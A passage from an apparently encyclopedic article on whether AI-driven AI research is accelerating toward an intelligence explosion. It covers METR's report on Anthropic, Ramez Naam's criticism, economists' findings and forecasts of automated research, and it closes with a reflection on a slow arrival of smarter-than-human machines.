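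Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that the details might show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Outsiders can't work this out from released models either. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but scores from unreleased models rule this out.

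In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. Even if individuals did become 12 times as productive, the company as a whole could be working only twice as fast. This would happen if AI made a little over half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. This is More's objection on a small scale, because the slowest parts of the work limit how much faster research can go.

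A doubled pace isn't yet a self-sustaining acceleration. The condition E > 1 concerns progress with a fixed amount of computing, but Anthropic's computing kept growing during the year, although its growth didn't speed up. One year is also too short to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a temporary one. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had no confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that a system able to design its own successor without people has not arrived and is "not inevitable".

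### Naam's criticism

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong. They use much the same public evidence, so such a large disagreement suggests that nobody yet knows how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

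Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons: AI systems could automate only short pieces of research, returns were diminishing, further progress would take exponentially more computing and money, and the pace of progress showed no sign of increasing. METR's report weakens the last reason, at least for one company. The Noahpinion article also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that progress has accelerated but find that each further gain costs more than the last. These findings are compatible, because a company can speed up for years while each advance costs more, as long as it can keep paying.

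In November, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI systems completing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than well-known forecasts implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had released less, whereas METR's November report covers only Anthropic.

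METR and Naam could both be right. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones improved at their usual rate, particularly if it is much easier to check whether an algorithm runs faster than whether a research question was worth asking. In that case, AI companies might see an intelligence explosion in their test results while hospitals and builders noticed little change.

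In September 2026, a group of more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, wrote that tentative extrapolations suggested that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months. If Naam is right about real tasks, an extrapolation from benchmarks would give too early a date. With a stronger feedback loop, automation would arrive sooner than extrapolated.

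### If smarter minds arrived slowly

Human brains would no longer be the only source of new technology even if Hanson, More and Naam were right about speed, and the first smarter-than-human machine took thirty years to design a better one while the world economy kept growing at 3% a year.

Our species appeared about 300,000 years ago, and for most of that time its tools changed too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Despite this slow progress, the arrival of humans led to a different kind of future for chimpanzees, whose survival in the wild now depends largely on what people decide to do with forests.

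It also gave chimpanzees a great deal of time, which they had no way to use. Over thirty years, people could test the machine, pass laws and perhaps raise their own abilities, and forecasters would build up the record of its work that they lacked at first. A slow arrival would therefore reduce the loss of foresight that Vinge predicted much more than it reduced the gap in understanding.

Acceleration mainly affects whether people have time to respond and whether the change is the sudden break that Vinge imagined in 1993. Noah Smith, who publishes *Noahpinion*, doubts that an intelligence explosion is the right thing to debate. In his introduction to Naam's September article, he expected the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not an explosion came first. The Surge, which More presented as an alternative to the singularity, also includes superintelligent machines, but they join the economy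 gradually. It would still be a singularity by the institute's definition, though it would take decades to change the world.
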